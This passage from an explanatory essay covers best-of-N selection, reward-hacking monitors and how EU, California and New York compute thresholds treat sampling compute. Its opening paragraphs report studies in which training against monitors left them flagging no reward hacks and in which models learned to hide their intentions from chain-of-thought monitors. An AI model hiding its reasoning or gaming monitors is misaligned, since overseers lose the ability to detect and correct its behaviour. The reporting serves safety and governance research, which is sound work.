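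Some forms of training can stop a monitor from detecting any reward hacks. *Proactive Monitoring and Mitigation of Reward Hacking in Recursively Improving AI* (2026) replayed 553 labeled responses through models before and after training, and used frozen monitors to read the models' internal states. In some runs, the training loss directly included a penalty from the monitor. By the end of those runs, the monitor used in training flagged none of the responses, for all four types of monitor and in all three repetitions. When the penalty instead lowered the reward, two of the monitors still flagged nearly all the known hacks. The text was the same throughout, so the direct penalty must have changed the internal states that the monitors read, which best-of-N does not do.

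Some work supports using monitors in training despite these results. *Steering RL Training* found that penalizing flagged samples reduced reward hacking more than removing them from training did, although penalties from inaccurate monitors did more harm to coding ability. OpenAI's 2025 study *CoT Monitoring* found that adding a monitor of the model's written reasoning to the reward helped when optimization was light, but with heavier optimization models learned to hide their intentions. *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* tentatively favors more use of such signals in training, while accepting that this partly optimizes for hidden misbehavior.

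*When is it better to train on the alignment proxy*, a reply to MacDermott, points out that ordinary training objectives already contain many imperfect measures of alignment. How well a developer can measure alignment later depends on what it leaves out of training. If the system also uses best-of-N, the developer should therefore keep at least one good monitor out of both training and selection.

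### What counts as training compute

Drawing 100 answers and keeping the best takes the same compute whether the best answer goes to a user or into a training set, but laws with compute thresholds may treat the two cases differently. Under the EU's AI Act, a general-purpose model can be classed as having "systemic risk", which brings stricter rules, if its cumulative training compute exceeds 10^25 floating-point operations. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain which compute developers should count towards this total.

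The European Commission counts the computation used to generate private synthetic training data toward a model's training computation, even for samples the developer discards. If a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the top 10, all 100 count. Generation can account for most of the total. By a common estimate, generating a token takes about a third as much computation as training on it, so generating the 100 samples takes about 3.3 times as much as training once on the best 10.

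Developers need not count the training of reward models, model evaluations or the generation of synthetic data that is publicly accessible. The cumulative compute total covers only work that improves the model before deployment, so it leaves out selecting among samples for users. A company that adds best-of-64 to another firm's model would probably not become the model's provider. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a company becomes the provider only when its modification uses more than a third of the original training compute.

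California's SB 53 applies to frontier models, which it defines by a threshold of 10^26 operations. According to Orrick's *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), a law firm's summary, the total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modifications. The computation used to sample answers during reinforcement learning therefore seems to count, whatever the answers' scores. If a developer samples 100 answers and fine-tunes on the best 10, it is less clear whether the computation used to generate the other 90 counts, because the definition does not mention data generation. Selecting among answers when the model is in use does not modify the model, so the computation involved probably falls outside the definition.

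The version of New York's RAISE Act that the legislature passed in 2025 also set its threshold by training compute, and it covered some models distilled from larger ones. Later amendments brought the Act closer to California's law. Neither approach counts the compute used to answer users toward the threshold.

A training-compute threshold determines which models a law covers, but it does not limit which uses a developer must consider. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, the law addresses foreseeable and material risks that a frontier model could contribute to at least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to $1 billion in damage. Best-of-N adds nothing to training compute, but it is relevant to that risk if it makes such harm more likely.

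### Inference scaling and governance

The philosopher Toby Ord argued in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) that shifting computation from pre-training to inference could undermine rules based on training-compute thresholds. If a developer can make a model more capable by using more computation for each answer, two systems built on the same model may pose different risks, and a model below the threshold may perform like one above it. Ord also expected some benefits, such as stolen or openly released weights being less useful to people without much computation if the strongest performance requires a lot of it per task.

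Ord separately considered inference used during training, where a developer can spend heavily on finding good answers, distill them into the next model, and repeat. The resulting model is cheap to run, and the lab may see large gains before the public does. The EU's rule on discarded samples covers much of this computation, but not a model that stays below the threshold and relies on selection when it is used.

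Lennart Heim and Koessler gave a partial reply in 2024. They argued that regulators should use training compute as a first filter to identify models for closer examination, but not use it alone to decide what safeguards a model needs. Such a filter can be useful even if it misses some of the effects of selection. Their reply is also supported by the fact that best-of-N can make an output at most N times as likely as it is under the trained model, so what selection can achieve depends heavily on that model.

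The reply is weaker for tasks with reliable verifiers, where a few extra attempts can add a lot of capability. It also works only if the closer examination includes the selection procedure. A regulator could require developers to repeat their tests when they substantially raise N or change the scorer, just as they would after retraining. A fixed limit on N would be less useful, because whether a given N is harmful can depend on the scorer.

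Developers' own frameworks can also account for selection. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework called for capability tests that approximate what an adversary could get from a model with the highest system settings and the best available supporting software. For some tasks, that should include repeated sampling with a verifier. The company's SRE-Bench figures for GPT-6 Astra, which compare one attempt with four, are of this kind and suit a test of dangerous capabilities. To test how safely a product behaves, a developer would need two other figures: the share of prompts with at least one harmful candidate among the N, and the share for which the deployed scorer returns a harmful candidate.
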